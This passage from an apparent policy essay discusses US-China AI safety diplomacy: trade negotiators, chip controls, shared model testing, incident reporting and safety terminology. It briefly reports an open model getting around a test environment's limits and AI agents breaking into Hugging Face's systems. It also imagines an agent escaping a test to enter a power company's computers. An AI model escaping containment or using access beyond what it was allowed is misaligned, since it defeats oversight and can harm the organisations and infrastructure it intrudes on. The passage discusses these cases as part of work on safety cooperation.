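The United States abandoned the talks in 2025. The Trump administration took up AI safety again only when Mythos made the danger hard to ignore, and it could change its mind again. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and he has called efforts to constrain it a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China. After the summit, he repeated that he meant to outpace China.

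Bessent's explanation of the dialogue also gave Chinese officials reasons for suspicion. According to Fudan University, he said China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead, and that Washington would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI and spread them around the world. Cai's objection to American-made rules is partly a response to such ambitions. It is harder for Chinese scientists to argue for shared safety standards at home when American officials describe those standards as American values.

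Chip policy adds to the problem. The licences for the H200 required that the US government receive a share of the revenue and that the chips pass through the United States for testing. The testing requirement raised Chinese fears of tampering. A House committee had meanwhile advanced a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, and the White House had accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. Each measure has its own justification, but together they make it easy for Chinese officials to treat safety as one more pretext.

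The two governments have also assigned AI to their lead trade negotiators, Bessent and He Lifeng. Both have the authority to reach an agreement, which the diplomats in Geneva may have lacked. But a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could now delay talks on AI accidents, and neither man is an expert in technical questions such as how to test a model for deception.

### Work the institutes could do

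That gap is where China's universities and institutes have most to offer. Shared testing is the most promising area, because Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and Concordia AI already have the staff and the results. It would also fill a need at home, since Sheehan says Chinese companies test for severe risks far less than the leading American ones, partly because complying with content rules takes so much of their effort. An open model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 would make a good first subject. Anyone can download it, so teams in both countries could run the same test and compare scores without asking a company for confidential information. The British AI Security Institute has already tested K3, which got around the limits of one of the institute's test environments in August 2026.

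Reporting incidents needs more preparation than the September announcement suggests. If an AI agent escaped from a test in Hangzhou and entered the computers of an American power company, the Americans would want to know within hours whether someone had ordered it, whether it was still running and how to stop it. Xiao warns that governments may find it increasingly hard to tell a malfunction from an attack. Scholars can draft the form that officials would fill in, run exercises with it and study incidents afterwards, though they cannot answer an emergency call for their government. Engineers already do some of this work across borders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

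Both jobs depend on common terms, and Tsinghua and Brookings have the longest record of work on these, with three reports on terminology. Their next list could start with the words governments have used since May 2026. "Incident" has no published definition, "involved" has no minimum threshold, and the White House and laboratories use "SI" to mean different things. An officer who receives a report over the new channel of *shikong*, or loss of control, would need to know immediately whether it meant one runaway agent or something far larger.
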